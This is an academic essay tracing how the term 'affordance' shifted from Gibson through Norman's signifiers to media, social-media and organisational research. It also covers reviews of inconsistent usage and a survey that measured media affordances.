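Norman (2008) gave up correcting people's use of "affordance." In *Signifiers, not affordances*, a column for the magazine *Interactions*, he told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers, by which he meant perceptible signs that someone can interpret. He later explained, with some sympathy for the people he had scolded, that they had needed a word for marking where to tap or swipe and had taken the nearest one because no suitable word existed.

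The term "signifier" covered more than marks on a screen. Norman's main example is a traveller who runs onto a railway platform and sees no train. If people are waiting there, the train has probably not arrived yet. If the platform is empty, it has probably left. The traveller learns this from the crowd even though nobody put it there as a message. A track worn across a field and a flag that happens to show the wind direction are also signifiers.

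Norman's 2008 definition of "signifier" was looser than "affordance", the word it was meant to replace. It covered "any physically perceivable cue", and almost everything a person can see is a cue to something. A traveller who sees the empty platform learns something about a train, but only indirectly what he can do. In his 2013 book, Norman narrowed the word to indicators that communicate appropriate behaviour to a person, which brought it back to the problem the designers had.

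The 2013 book changed the definition of "affordance" instead of making the replacement Norman had promised in 1999. He now defined it as a relationship between an object's properties and the capabilities of the agent who might use it, and stressed that it is not a property. A chair that is too heavy for someone to lift does not afford lifting to that person. He wrote that affordances determine what actions are possible, and signifiers communicate where the action should take place. In a note on his website about *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition*, Norman described the science as unchanged apart from the addition of signifiers. That understates the revision, because he had also made the definition depend on the user again.

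One of Norman's examples is a row of vertical pipes he saw across a service road in a public park. The pipes appeared to block the road, but they were rubber, and a park vehicle drove straight over them. The road afforded passage to any car, and the pipes were a misleading signifier that kept the public out. The case fits awkwardly into Gaver's table, which has a cell for possible actions that no information suggests but none for possible actions that information appears to rule out.

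The revised text keeps some of the older usage. Norman writes that "glass affords transparency", although transparency is a feature of glass, not something people do with it. He also says that some signifiers, such as a door handle, are simply perceived affordances, so he did not drop the older term entirely. Even so, the central distinction is much clearer than it was in 1988.

### One button in four states

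The successive vocabularies are easiest to compare on a single object. Imagine a message form with the word "Send" at the bottom, and a user who can see the screen, read English and work a mouse. The action in question is sending the message by clicking on that word. (Clicking alone would not separate the cases, because the user can click anywhere.)

The button may work, or it may do nothing, perhaps because a programmer forgot to connect it. It may also look clickable, with a raised edge and a shadow, or flat, like any other word on the page. Gibson did not write about on-screen buttons, so the entries in his column are inferred from his definition.

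| The button | Gibson | Norman in 1988 | Gaver | Norman in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, looks clickable | Affordance, with information for perceiving it | Affordance, perceived and actual | Perceptible affordance | Affordance with a signifier |
| Works, looks flat | Affordance, without information for perceiving it | Unclear: the property is actual, but nothing gives a clue to it | Hidden affordance | Affordance without a signifier |
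| Dead, looks clickable | No affordance, only misinformation | Affordance, perceived but not actual | False affordance | Misleading signifier, no affordance |
| Dead, looks flat | No affordance | No affordance | Correct rejection | Neither |

The vocabularies differ most when a button's appearance doesn't match its function. If a tester reports, in Norman's 1988 terms, that the Send button "has no affordance", the problem could be in the design or the code. The button may work but look flat, in which case somebody has to redraw it, or it may look fine but do nothing when clicked, in which case somebody has to repair the code. Gaver's terms and Norman's later ones distinguish these cases, which is the best practical reason for keeping the possibility of an action separate from the sign of it.

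The table holds only for the user described. A raised edge does not help a blind person who uses a screen reader, so a button that is perceptible to a sighted colleague may be hidden from him unless the programmer has also labelled it in the code. Someone with a tremor may be unable to hold the pointer on a small target, and so unable to send the message by clicking. Gibson's definition and Norman's 2013 definition account for this, but Norman's 1988 definition does not because it covers only the button's properties.

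Gaver and Norman would also explain the raised edge differently. Gaver held that it is not an arbitrary symbol, because its shading conveys depth without relying on convention. Norman attributed buttons and scroll bars largely to learned convention. Each is right about part of the button. Shading can make a rectangle seem to stand out from the page, much as light does on a solid object. But unlike a solid button, which moves when pressed, a drawn one does whatever a programmer has decided. The user infers from the label and from experience with other programs that pressing it will send the message rather than delete it.

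### What do designers need?

Norman has a strong but limited case for attending to perception, because people act on what they think is possible. In an invented dialogue in the 2013 book, a designer builds a restaurant guide in which swiping up opens the menu, and can't understand why nobody finds the menus. He adds arrows and proposes to call them affordances. His mentor points out that users could already swipe, and that the arrows are signifiers.

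Norman concludes that signifiers are more important than affordances in design. This holds for someone adding signifiers to a finished system, but somebody first had to decide that the guide would show menus, and without menus no arrow would have helped. Norman says in the same chapter that designers need both, and McGrenere and Ho's distinction between usefulness and usability explains why.

In *Once Again, The Doorknob*, the net artist and design teacher Olia Lialina (2019) argues that Norman was promoting a particular view of computers when he turned Gibson's possibilities for action into clues. In a 1990 essay, Norman had written that the computer of the future should be invisible, and that people want to go through a door without thinking about the doorknob. Lialina answers that a computer can be programmed to do almost anything, and that designers who hide this behind a few obvious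 buttons are making decisions for their users. As evidence that people will think about interfaces, she points to her archive of home-made web pages, whose builders put the interface in plain view. She wants to separate the word "affordance" from Norman and use it for possibilities of action.

Her charge is fair to the 1988 book, where Norman dropped the user from the definition and added clues, but less fair to his later work. She quotes his corrections about perceived affordances but doesn't discuss signifiers or his relational definition of 2013, which gives her much of what she asks for. Her own formula also leaves out skill. In her view, the computer's core affordance is that it can become anything, so long as people have the option to program it. Most people with that option lack the skill, and on Gibson's definition a computer affords them much less than it affords a programmer.

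Kaptelinin and Nardi disagree with nearly everyone who wants to go back to Gibson. They argue that he developed his concept for animals that move about and handle things, and that extending it to human technology would turn it into a different concept. They keep the idea of a possibility for action but base it on the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and his successors, who held that tools and other products of culture mediate what people do. On their account, an affordance involves a person, a tool and the thing the person uses the tool on.

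On this view, a tool has two kinds of affordance that must work together. Handling affordances are possibilities for operating the tool, such as gripping a knife by its handle, and effecter affordances are possibilities for using it to change something else, such as cutting with the blade. An alarm clock may make it obvious that one can set a time but not how to do it. Kaptelinin and Nardi also describe affordances for maintaining a tool, for combining it with others, and for learning to use it, as when a small icon shows where to plug in a USB cable.

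The distinction between handling and effecter affordances explains the dead Send button, which has only a handling affordance because the user can click it but the click does nothing to the message. McGrenere and Ho can give almost the same explanation without a new foundation, by treating clicking and sending as two affordances, one nested in the other. The case for a new foundation must therefore rest on something else.

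Kaptelinin and Nardi mainly disagree with Gibson's claim that affordances don't depend on the observer's needs. They reply that people adjust tools to suit their needs, by sharpening a knife or charging a battery. I don't think this refutes him. Sharpening changes the knife, and the sharper knife affords cuts that the blunt one didn't, whether or not the cook needs to make them. Their point about tools and abilities is stronger. A person can switch tools in a second, which changes what she can do, while Gibson's examples mostly concern bodies that change slowly. Even so, a follower of Gibson could count a tool as part of a person's ability while she holds it.

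Kaptelinin and Nardi also compare several writers with Gibson on five of his assumptions, and the comparison complicates the view that Norman ruined the concept. They find that only Norman fully agrees with Gibson on three of the five: affordances don't depend on the actor's needs, natural and cultural surroundings belong together, and the chief question is how people perceive affordances. McGrenere and Ho, who had urged a return to something near Gibson's definition, depart from him on the chief question, since they care about what a product can do as well as how people see it. On whether an affordance is a relation, Kaptelinin and Nardi judge that Norman had moved towards Gibson by 1999.

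### Did signifiers catch on?

Some working designers kept using "affordance" after Norman changed his vocabulary. Lialina cites a 2018 article by a design firm, Tubik Studio, on "how to use affordances" in interfaces, which treats affordances as if they were elements of an app, like menus and photographs. The article draws on a 2015 list that sorts affordances into explicit, hidden, pattern, metaphorical, false and negative ones. Both the article and the list appeared after Norman's revised book, and both use "affordance" for much of what he had by then renamed "signifiers."

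Researchers have kept the word too. *The Case for Design Affordances* (Koutamanis, 2025) appeared in *Ecological Psychology*, the journal that had published the 2003 debate over definitions. But its title is weak evidence about the use of "signifier", because Norman's settled advice in 2013 was to use both words for different things. A designer who still writes "affordance" has ignored him only if she means a signifier, such as the circle on the screen.

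## How did media and organisation researchers widen the word?

Sociologists and media researchers adopted "affordance" for the reason Harwood and Hafezieh gave, to avoid choosing between a technology's properties and the meanings people read into it. Technological determinists think the properties decide how people behave, so they find it hard to explain why two families use the same phone differently. Social constructivists emphasise the meanings, but a device's properties limit what people can do with it however they interpret it, and constructivists find those limits hard to explain.

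The sociologist Ian Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, borrowed Gibson's concept to find a middle ground between these positions. Sociologists had concentrated on how society shapes technology, and he proposed a way of studying how technology shapes social life. He argued against Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar, who denied that technologies have inherent properties, and he reinterpreted case studies that constructivists had used to support their view. He wrote that affordances "frame, while not determining" what people can do with an object. He also kept Gibson's point that one object may offer different things to different species.

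Schrock (2015), in *Communicative Affordances of Mobile Media*, compares the study of affordances with the technology acceptance model, which predicts whether people will adopt a tool from how useful and easy to use they judge it to be. That model explains little about someone who adopts a phone and then uses it for something nobody expected, whereas researchers who study affordances assume that one device can serve many goals. On the blog Cyborgology, the sociologist Jenny Davis defends the word on similar grounds against Martin Oliver, who wanted to give it up. She argues that it lets researchers discuss how people and technical objects influence each other.

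Other sociologists, including Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2010) in *Bodies, technologies and action possibilities*, questioned whether the concept, as their colleagues usually applied it, was adequate for sociology. One reason to share their doubt is that determinists and constructivists can both agree that phones permit calling, so claiming that a technology permits something does not settle their disagreement. Settling it would require specifying which people can do which things and where the limit lies, and researchers tended to leave out these details as they widened the word.

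To follow the changes, suppose a messaging app lets Ana set a timer so that a message she sends to Ben vanishes from both their phones after 24 hours. In Gibson's sense, the app affords Ana sending a message that Ben can read today but can't find in the chat next week. It affords this only to someone who can work the timer, and it does so even when Ana has nothing to hide. It also affords harm, because if Ana threatens Ben, he loses the evidence unless he copies it within the day.

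### From bodies to conversations

Unlike climbing a stair, ending a conversation politely requires another person who understands what you are doing. Researchers who studied the internet and mobile phones therefore began to write of "social affordances", and Hutchby of "communicative" ones. Gibson had anticipated this with his postbox example and his remark that behaviour affords behaviour. By 1996 Gaver had also extended his account to social life. He described how a group's email habits changed when its members moved from a fast connection to a slow dial-up one. He preferred the term "affordances for sociality", which kept attention on the physical surroundings that made social life possible.

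*The Affordances of Social Media Platforms* (Bucher and Helmond, 2017) describes the case that best supports this extension. In November 2015, Twitter replaced the star on its "favorite" button with a heart and renamed the action "like". Norman would probably have called this a change of signifier, since users could still click in the same place. But users had been clicking the star to agree with someone, to mark a post for later reading, or to close an exchange without replying. One wrote that he was now too scared to click in case somebody got the wrong idea. A click can end a conversation politely only if the other person reads it that way, much as Gibson's postbox lets people mail letters only where there is a postal service. So by changing the sign, Twitter may have removed something that people could really do. Someone who applied "affordance" only to bodily actions would have missed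 this.

When media and organisation researchers widened the word, they gave up the idea that affordances are perceived directly. Schrock is open about this, saying that people discover what a phone is good for by learning and tinkering as they pursue their goals. The concept loses little, because its definition does not depend on direct perception.

A more serious problem is that some definitions no longer separate an affordance from its outcome. Schrock defines communicative affordances as interactions between perceived usefulness and a technology's objective qualities "that alter communicative practices or habits". If nobody's habits changed, there would be no affordance. Yet his own example, a social network that lets parents announce a birth faster than by post, doesn't need that condition. On Gibson's definition, the network affords the announcement even to parents who never make one.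 Hector Postigo, whom Bucher and Helmond quote, goes further, defining social affordances as "the social structures that take shape" in association with a technical structure, which makes them entirely outcomes.

In this vocabulary, Ana's timer affords speaking off the record. This could mean that she can use it to signal to Ben not to repeat what she says, which is a claim of Gibson's kind and holds only if Ben understands the signal. It could also mean that friends who use the timer become franker with each other. That is a claim about an outcome, and to test it a researcher would have to compare their conversations with and without the timer.

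### From single objects to whole platforms

Gibson wrote about surfaces, tools and other animals, and designers about handles and buttons. Media researchers wanted to describe Facebook, or mobile phones in general. The most influential list of affordances came from danah boyd, who studied teenagers and social media. She attributed four to social network sites: persistence, replicability, scalability and searchability. She argued that all four arise because these sites consist of bits, which are easier to copy, store and search than atoms. Schrock's similar list for mobile media has portability, availability, locatability and multimediality (one device handles text, sound and pictures).

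Bucher and Helmond call these high-level affordances and distinguish them from low-level ones, which researchers locate in particular buttons and screens. They found that many researchers who use "affordance" in the low-level sense do so only in passing, as another word for a feature such as Twitter's 140-character limit.

The high-level lists have a good practical justification. Companies such as Facebook change their features constantly, so a study of one button may be out of date before it is published, and a single button may make little difference to anyone. A more general description also allows researchers to compare very different technologies. Schrock mentions Allison Woodruff and Paul Aoki, who attributed the rapid spread of push-to-talk mobile phones to affordances like those of instant messaging on a computer, although the two technologies have very few features in common.

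But the lists leave out the action. Gibson's examples were things an animal does, such as sitting, grasping and mailing. "Searchability" can be turned back into an action, since somebody can search old posts, but persistence is a feature of the posts, not something a person does. To recover an affordance from it, one must add an agent and an action, as in "posts that persist afford an employer reading what a job applicant wrote at sixteen".

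Sartori would have accepted the omission if the writers had stated it, but few readers of the four-item lists would guess that anything was missing. In this usage, Ana's app affords "ephemerality". This lets us compare the app with a telephone call, which also normally leaves no transcript, but it doesn't tell us what Ana or Ben can do.

### From one animal to an organisation

Organisation researchers have a further reason to depart from Gibson, because they study what people can do together. In 2012 Jeffrey Treem and Paul Leonardi identified four affordances of social media that affect communication inside organisations:

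- visibility, when colleagues can see what someone does or knows
- persistence, when what someone has posted stays available
- editability, when people can rework what they write
- association, when the software shows links between people, or between people and content

Treem and Leonardi defended the approach as a way to "transcend the particularities of any technology or its features, and focus on communicative outcomes", as Bucher and Helmond quote them. They were open about their interest in the results for communication, but a reader who takes the four terms in Gibson's sense will think the terms refer to what people could do, whether or not anyone did it.

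The wider usage is valuable for describing what only a group can do, which a researcher who considered one user at one screen could not describe. Bucher and Helmond discuss Zheng and Yu's study of Free Lunch for Children, a charity campaign on the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo. Schools that took part had to post photographs of the lunches they served so that the public could check how donations were used. No single follower could have inspected every school. Zheng and Yu found that Weibo afforded the campaigners "enforcing transparency", among other things.

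Replacing the animal with a whole campaign, as in the Weibo case, can also hide what the campaign contributes. The schools posted photographs because the campaign required it, so the transparency came from a rule as well as from Weibo. A campaign with the same software but no such rule, or no authority over schools, would have produced much less transparency. Warren could express a climber's ability as a leg length, but an organisation's ability consists of rules, authority and staff time. A researcher who writes only that "Weibo affords transparency" credits their effects to the software. The same technology can also affect members of an organisation differently. Visibility at work allows a manager to watch an employee, and may leave the employee with fewer ways to avoid being watched.

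Organisation researchers also often gave up Gibson's rule that affordances don't depend on what anyone wants. Schrock quotes a definition from Ann Majchrzak and colleagues in which an affordance is a "mutuality of actor intentions and technology capabilities". This is close to Koffka's view of the postbox. The motive is understandable, since these researchers want to know why two departments with identical software end up working differently. The departments' aims help explain the difference, but they can do that without being part of the affordance.

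If Ana and Ben work for the same firm, the timer on their disappearing messages lets staff discuss a decision without leaving a record, so an auditor can't read the discussion later. The claim that disappearing messages afford the organisation confidentiality is true for the staff but leaves out the auditor.

### From what is there to what people expect

The communication researchers Peter Nagy and Gina Neff proposed the term "imagined affordance" in 2015 because they thought earlier definitions neglected what people believe and feel about a technology. In their account, imagined affordances emerge between users' perceptions and expectations, the way the technology works, and its designers' intentions. *Rethinking Affordance* (2019), Scarlett and Zeilinger's introduction to a special issue of the journal *Media Theory*, describes one of Nagy and Neff's examples. Many people believed that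 their social media feeds gave them objective access to their friends' posts, when an algorithm was choosing which posts to show. They acted on this mistaken belief, so a researcher needs to know about it to explain their behaviour.

This part of the defence would also justify Norman's "perceived affordance". Nagy and Neff added designers' expectations and users' emotions to that concept and, most importantly, applied it to systems that learn. Bucher and Helmond cite Bucher's own research on what users believe about social media algorithms. Someone who thinks the feed drops friends she ignores might click "like" on their posts to keep them in view. The system learns from clicks, so it may then show her more of their posts. Her belief would then have changed what the platform shows her, whether or not it was correct at first, whereas believing that a stair is lower does not change its height.

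That is a reason to study beliefs, but not to make them part of the affordance. In the feed example, her clicks changed the system, and a researcher can describe the belief, the clicks and the changed feed separately. Readers can tell from the word "imagined" that this is not Gibson's concept, but they lose that cue when a later writer cites the work without the adjective.

Suppose Ana confesses something to Ben on an app with a message timer because she thinks nobody can keep a copy. Ben photographs his screen with another phone. Nagy and Neff would call an unrecorded confession an imagined affordance of the timer, which explains why Ana wrote what she did. Gibson would say that the timer never afforded this and that Ana was misinformed. The two descriptions are compatible, but anyone advising Ana about the app would need Gibson's.

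### Every scale at once

Joshua McVeigh-Schultz and Nancy Baym, also in 2015, asked users what a technology let them do. They interviewed romantic partners who used Couple, an app that its makers promoted as a "social network of two". The partners had little idea how other pairs used the app, so they had to make sense of it on their own. In Social Media Collective's *New Directions in Affordance Theory*, a short summary of the research, McVeigh-Schultz explains that people experience affordances as nested layers. They may refer to the infrastructure, the device, the app or a single feature, and they compare each app with the alternatives. The partners described the same kinds of technical structure as either a choice or a constraint, depending on the point they were making.

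Gibson's definition can accommodate nesting, as McGrenere and Ho had shown with clicking and editing. But McVeigh-Schultz and Baym's "vernacular affordance" lacks an independent check like the one Warren's biomechanical model provided. An interviewer who asks people what an app affords, and accepts their answers as its affordances, has nothing to compare the answers with. The answers are good evidence of how people understand the app, which is what McVeigh-Schultz and Baym set out to study, but weaker evidence of what the app makes possible.

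Their attention to scale is still the most useful of these innovations for understanding Ana's message. The feature makes the message vanish after a day, but Ben's device may let him take a screenshot before then, and at the level of infrastructure, a backup service may have copied the chat overnight. If the couple dislike the timer, they can also use a different app. Someone who says that "disappearing messages afford privacy" has usually considered only the feature.

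### Users, developers and advertisers

Nearly all of these writers treated the person at the screen as the counterpart of Gibson's animal. Bucher and Helmond saw no necessary reason for this. A social media company mediates between parties with different aims, including end-users, advertisers and the developers who write software that connects to its platform. Each can do different things with the platform. Their best example is Facebook's Like button. A reader can click it to express approval, and the owner of another website can add it to their pages. Data from those clicks goes back to Facebook, which makes it available to advertisers through interfaces that ordinary users never see.

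Bucher and Helmond ask whose possibilities are at stake, a question that the lists of high-level affordances had dropped. They can therefore say that the same button lets one party express approval and gives another information for selling, and that a company may have designed it mainly for the second. A study of end-users alone could not show this. An advertiser is a company and has no body, but one can still specify its ability in terms of its budget, staff and access to certain tools.

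They go further and ask what end-users "afford or do to technology". Gibson had already described affordances between people, such as what a buyer affords a seller. However, if users afford a platform data, the platform takes the place of the animal, and "afford" means little more than "supply", which the verb could mean before Gibson coined "affordance".

The disappearing message affects people Ana may not have considered. A developer who sells software for archiving chats may have no way to save hers. An advertiser that relies on the content of old messages has less to work with. The company that runs the app gains something to advertise, and perhaps a smaller storage bill. Whether these effects are affordances depends on whether one can name an action. In the developer's case the action is archiving the chat, but the smaller storage bill is only an outcome.

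By this stage, a sentence such as "disappearing messages afford privacy" could mean that Ana can send Ben a message that he will not have next week, that she believes she can, that people who use the feature have become more private, or that the company designed the feature for private people. Evidence for one of these claims would not support the others. Sandra Evans and colleagues later proposed criteria for ruling out some of these meanings.

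### Does digital technology need a different concept?

The researchers discussed so far mostly kept Gibson's vocabulary and changed what it covered. Scarlett and Zeilinger think the vocabulary itself needs rethinking. They observe that researchers routinely list the affordances of digital products but seldom revise the concept, which Gibson developed for physical surroundings that living perceivers can experience. Much of what a computer does, however, is out of sight. They also cite the geographer Nancy Ettlinger, who argued in 2018 that algorithms need their own theory of affordance.

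Scarlett and Zeilinger use deletion as an example, and it bears directly on Ana's timer. They take it from Matthew Kirschenbaum, a digital media scholar who distinguished what software presents to the user from the physical traces on the machine. When someone empties the recycle bin on a computer, the system marks the file's space as free for reuse. The file disappears from the screen, but its data may remain on the disk until something overwrites it. Scarlett and Zeilinger suggest that Gaver would probably call deletability a false affordance, and they note that Treem and Leonardi emphasise the opposite, the persistence of digital information.

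Specifying who is acting removes the contradiction. Suppose Ana's app deletes messages as Kirschenbaum describes. She can remove a message from the chat, but for a while an investigator with the phone and the right software may still be able to recover it. Gibson's definition allows for this because the two people have different abilities. Deletion is therefore a good reason to name the agent rather than to replace the concept.

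Invisibility does not require a new concept either. Gibson's shark under calm water and Gaver's hidden affordances already cover possibilities that nobody can see. Scarlett and Zeilinger partly acknowledge this in Gaver's case, but they treat invisibility as an affordance in its own right, with WhatsApp's encryption as one example. Like persistence, invisibility is a property rather than an affordance. Encryption affords two people a conversation that an eavesdropper can intercept but not read.

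Scarlett and Zeilinger also discuss driving systems and robots that take in a scene and work out which actions it permits. They conclude that the agent no longer has to be a living being, and add that such a system really detects the affordances of pixels, since it has access only to an image. The first conclusion seems right and requires little change to the concept, because a car has a width and a turning circle much as a climber has legs. The second claim confuses an affordance with the information about it. A gap in traffic either is or isn't wide enough for the car. The system gets information about the gap from the image, just as a pedestrian gets it from light, and the system can be wrong.

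Their argument about feedback is harder to answer. Warren's stairs stayed the same height whoever looked at them, but a social media feed collects data about its user and rearranges itself accordingly. What it affords her therefore changes as she acts, and may differ from what it affords another user. Companies can also change the feed for everyone at once, as Twitter did in February 2016 when it began to put the posts it judged best at the top by default.

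Gibson did consider surroundings that respond to an animal's actions, since he thought other animals offered the richest affordances of all. Such a feed is more like a chess opponent than a staircase, but a chess opponent makes one move at a time in full view, while the company adjusts the feed out of sight and for millions of people. In 1984 Warren published a ratio that another laboratory could test on its own stairs years later. A researcher who reports what a feed affords has to say whose feed it was and on what date, and other researchers may still be unable to repeat the test.

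## How inconsistent is the usage when researchers check it?

Hand-picked examples can make the use of almost any word look looser than it is. To measure how common loose usage is, researchers need to gather published work by a stated method and examine what its writers mean. McGrenere and Ho did this on a small scale in 2000 and found that eleven of nineteen papers in human-computer interaction departed from Gibson's sense. Reviewers have since reported inconsistency in communication research, social media research and information systems, but they don't all mean the same thing by "inconsistency".

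### What the reviewers read and found

Evans, Pearce and colleagues (2017), in *Explicating Affordances*, analysed 82 scholarly works on communication and technology and found three inconsistencies. Much of the research described a particular affordance without engaging earlier work on it, several studies listed affordances without developing each one, and some writers used the term for things that did not meet commonly accepted definitions of an affordance.

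Only the last of these faults concerns what "affordance" means. A researcher could follow Gibson's definition exactly and still ignore earlier studies of searchability, or list five affordances without explaining any of them. Those habits are a serious problem because they make findings hard to compare, but they don't show that the word can now mean anything.

For *Affordances and Information Systems Research* (2021), Mesgari, Mohajeri and Azad searched three leading journals in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. They found 21 articles with "affordance" or "affordances" in the title, abstract or keywords, but discarded seven because those articles referred to the concept only peripherally. They then added seven others by following citations.

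Mesgari and colleagues kept some articles whose writers said they were studying affordances but examined what users did or perceived. They therefore classified each article by its actual subject, whatever the writers had called it, and found that most concerned users' actions and the results.

Studying what people do is a reasonable way to find some affordances, because people can only do what is possible for them. If nurses enter patient records into a new system, the system affords entering records to those nurses. But if nurses never use the system, they may be unable to or may prefer paper, and a researcher can't tell which just by watching them.

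Mesgari and colleagues also describe a study that uses the word specifically. Strong and colleagues (2014) identified "capturing and archiving digital data about patients" as an affordance of electronic health records. They specified a database, staff who can type and know how to add and update records, and a clinic whose culture treats the data as belonging to the clinic rather than to individuals. The claim includes a feature, an ability, an action and a social setting. It lacks only Warren's measured threshold, and a manager could check it by asking a particular clerk to enter a record.

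In *Defining affordances in social media research*, a systematic literature review, Ronzhyn, Cardenal and Batlle (2022) found the term significantly blurred and its use inconsistent. To reduce the ambiguity, they proposed a single definition of social media affordances as "the perceived, actual, or imagined properties of social media" that emerge through technological, social and contextual relations, and that enable and constrain specific uses of a platform (quoted in Bossetta, 2024, *The Problems with Social Media Affordances and Digital Political Campaigning*).

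Bossetta, who studies how politicians campaign online, objects that perceived, actual and imagined properties together make up every property a platform has or could have, and that every relationship with technology is social and contextual. The definition therefore excludes only uses of social media that have no effect on behaviour. His objection is sound. Because the definition joins three meanings with "or", writers can each keep the meaning they already use and cite the definition to support it. Norman's 1988 definition had the same weakness in the version that reads "perceived or actual".

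Bossetta grants that Ronzhyn and colleagues' definition accurately covers the ways scholars use the word. His examples include applying "affordance" to hashtags, to the practice of sharing and reacting to posts, and to the capability of targeting political advertisements. He calls the concept ambiguous because it covers features, perceptions, capabilities and practices, and vague because definitions broad enough to cover all of these exclude so little. His use of "vague" is closer to overextension than to the kind of vagueness "rush hour" has, where some minutes are borderline cases.

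The inconsistency also appears in reference works for students. *Affordances Theory* (Pan, 2026), an entry in an online handbook of theories, begins with the actions an actor can perform given the properties of objects, which is close to Gibson's definition. It then combines those properties with the actor's "needs, goals, and abilities". A student could easily conclude from this that an apple affords eating only to someone who is hungry.

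### Three criteria and six candidates

Evans and colleagues ended their review with three criteria for deciding whether something is an affordance. It must not be an object or a feature of an object, it must not be an outcome, and it must vary in degree. The first two follow from Gibson's definition, while the third is closer to McGrenere and Ho's proposal to score how easy an action is.

The table applies the criteria to six words common in writing about social media. The verdicts are new and do not come from Evans and colleagues.

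| Candidate | Is it a feature? | Is it an outcome? | Does it vary in degree? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | No | Hardly, since a phone has one or it doesn't | Not an affordance |
| Searchability | No, although the search box is | No | Yes | Affordance, once one says who can search for what |
| Harassment | No | Yes, if it means what someone suffered | Yes | Not an affordance, although the possibility of harassing someone is |
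| "Engagement" | No | Yes, as companies count it | Yes | Depends on the meaning |
| Anonymity | No, although a setting that hides names is | Partly | Yes | Borderline |
| Virality | No | Mostly | Yes | Borderline |

The camera is the easy case because a writer who means that a phone affords photographing a document can say so, and will then have to consider whether someone whose hands shake can do it. Searchability counts as an affordance because it is shorthand for an action and it varies between sites. One site lets a reader search every post since 2009 by keyword, while another only lets her scroll.

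"Harassment" can mean an outcome, as in "harassment rose after the redesign," or something people do. Gibson's concept of affordance included what an environment offers for ill, so a platform that lets a stranger send two hundred messages to a woman who has never replied affords harassment, even on a day when nobody harasses her. So whether harassment counts as an affordance depends on whether the writer means the possibility or the event, and rewording removes that ambiguity.

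"Engagement" needs even more rewording. A company measures engagement by clicks, comments and minutes spent, which are outcomes because they have already happened. A teacher may use the word for a pupil's absorption in a lesson, which is a state of mind. Someone else may mean that readers can reply to an article, which is an affordance more clearly called "replying."

Rewording helps less with anonymity. *Supporting Prosocial Behaviour in Online Communities through Social Media Affordances* (Kelly, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats anonymity as an affordance and examines how six platform features enable or constrain it, so it at least keeps the features separate from the affordance. Suppose a forum shows no names beside its posts but records each visitor's network address. It affords anonymity from other readers, but not from the administrators or a court that orders them to hand over their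 records. Specifying whom the writer is hiding from resolves that ambiguity. But a reader might still recognise him by his spelling, and the word "anonymous" doesn't specify how hard he must be to identify before he counts as unidentified. Whether he stays unidentified also depends on what happens after he posts, so it is an outcome.

Virality is borderline for another reason. A user can post a video, but whether it goes viral depends on a ranking system and millions of other people. Similarly, few people would say that a lottery ticket lets its holder win. But Scarantino allowed affordances that are only probable, and a campaign team with money, experience and a popular candidate may be able to get a video widely seen one time in five. It is useful to say that the platform affords the team "reaching a large audience" if the odds are one in five, but not if they are one in a million. No definition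 of affordance sets a cutoff between those odds.

The requirement that affordances vary in degree did little to distinguish them from other things, since harassment and virality vary in degree as much as searchability does. Applied strictly, it would even exclude some good examples of affordances. A locked file affords reading only to a person with the password, and this doesn't meaningfully vary in degree.

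Something can pass all three tests without being an affordance. A user's typing speed passes because it is neither a feature of the technology nor an outcome of using it, and it varies in degree, yet it is an ability. The criteria catch common mistakes, but a writer still has to state who can do what.

### Can a survey measure affordances?

In *Organizational Media Affordances* (Rice et al., 2017), the same four researchers, with Ronald Rice and Anu Sivunen, examined 120 articles that mentioned media affordances and found only three studies that measured them quantitatively. Most researchers interviewed or observed people and then assigned the affordance labels themselves.

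They began by collecting 79 terms that earlier writers had used for affordances of media. They turned these into phrases, sorted the phrases into groups and rejected some groups, such as "content mode" and "multitasking", as not affordances. After ranking the remaining phrases, they had 31 statements that completed the sentence "It is currently possible for me to…", such as "edit my information after I have posted it". They asked respondents to rate their agreement from 1 to 7, considering all the media available at work and judging what was possible whether or not they actually did it.

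This wording is better than most of the definitions the reviewers criticized because it includes a person, an action and a possibility, and explicitly excludes outcomes. But it did not fix every item. One statement for persistence was "have my information or comments stay available after I post them", in which the employee does nothing after posting.

Rice and colleagues sent the survey to all 3,394 employees of a public broadcaster in a Nordic country and received 450 usable answers, about 13 per cent. The respondents came from 24 professions and 37 departments, and their average age was 49. The researchers do not claim that the respondents represent the whole company.

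They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements which people tend to answer alike. It led them to six scales.

| Scale | Example of a statement | Mean agreement (1–7) | Internal consistency (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasiveness | Communicate with others while travelling | 5.70 | 0.84 |
| Editability | Create or edit a document collaboratively | 5.24 | 0.83 |
| Self-presentation | Adjust my profile to my preferences | 5.18 | 0.89 |
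| Searchability | Search for information or people by entering words | 4.94 | 0.89 |
| Visibility | See how many others have liked the same content | 4.70 | 0.96 |
| Awareness | Keep up to date with the progress of projects | 4.60 | 0.87 |

Alpha shows how consistently people answer the statements within a scale. Its usual maximum is 1, and researchers commonly accept 0.7, so all six scales hold together well. The scales are also reasonably distinct, because the statements in each have more in common with one another than with the other scales. (On one measure of this, the average share of variance that a scale explains in its own statements, the lowest value is 0.63 in the text and 0.60 in the table. Either is above the usual minimum of 0.5.)

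The groupings have some weak points. Editability and self-presentation first came out as a single group, and Rice and colleagues separated them because the ideas seemed different. A second analysis, which tested how well a proposed grouping fits the answers, supported the separation, but it used the same survey answers rather than a new sample. Persistence, which regularly appears on lists of social media affordances, did not form its own scale. Two of its three statements joined self-presentation, and the third fell between awareness and searchability.

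The labels also show how easily researchers can use one name for different affordances, which Evans and colleagues complained about when they criticized the neglect of earlier work. Treem and Leonardi used "visibility" to mean that colleagues can see what someone does or knows. In the survey, "visibility" covers likes, recommendations and notifications, while the statements about knowing what information colleagues have belong to "awareness". These two scales have the lowest correlation of any pair, 0.34. Combining the survey's visibility scores with findings about Treem and Leonardi's visibility would therefore mix two different affordances.

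The survey measured what respondents believed. The average answer to the statement "edit others' information after they have posted it" was 4.7, slightly on the agreeing side of neutral, and the answers varied a good deal (standard deviation 1.44). The respondents all worked for one company, but some may have had permissions that others lacked, some may have been thinking of shared documents and others of the intranet, and some may have been wrong. Each explanation has a different remedy, and the answers alone don't show which ones apply. A technician could find out by looking up who has permission to edit what, or by asking twenty employees to try.

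The missing answers show a similar problem. Only 362 of the 450 employees gave a usable answer about whether they could receive notifications of material similar to what they had just been viewing. The researchers treated "do not know" as missing. In Gibson's sense, whether the notifications were available to those employees didn't depend on what they knew.

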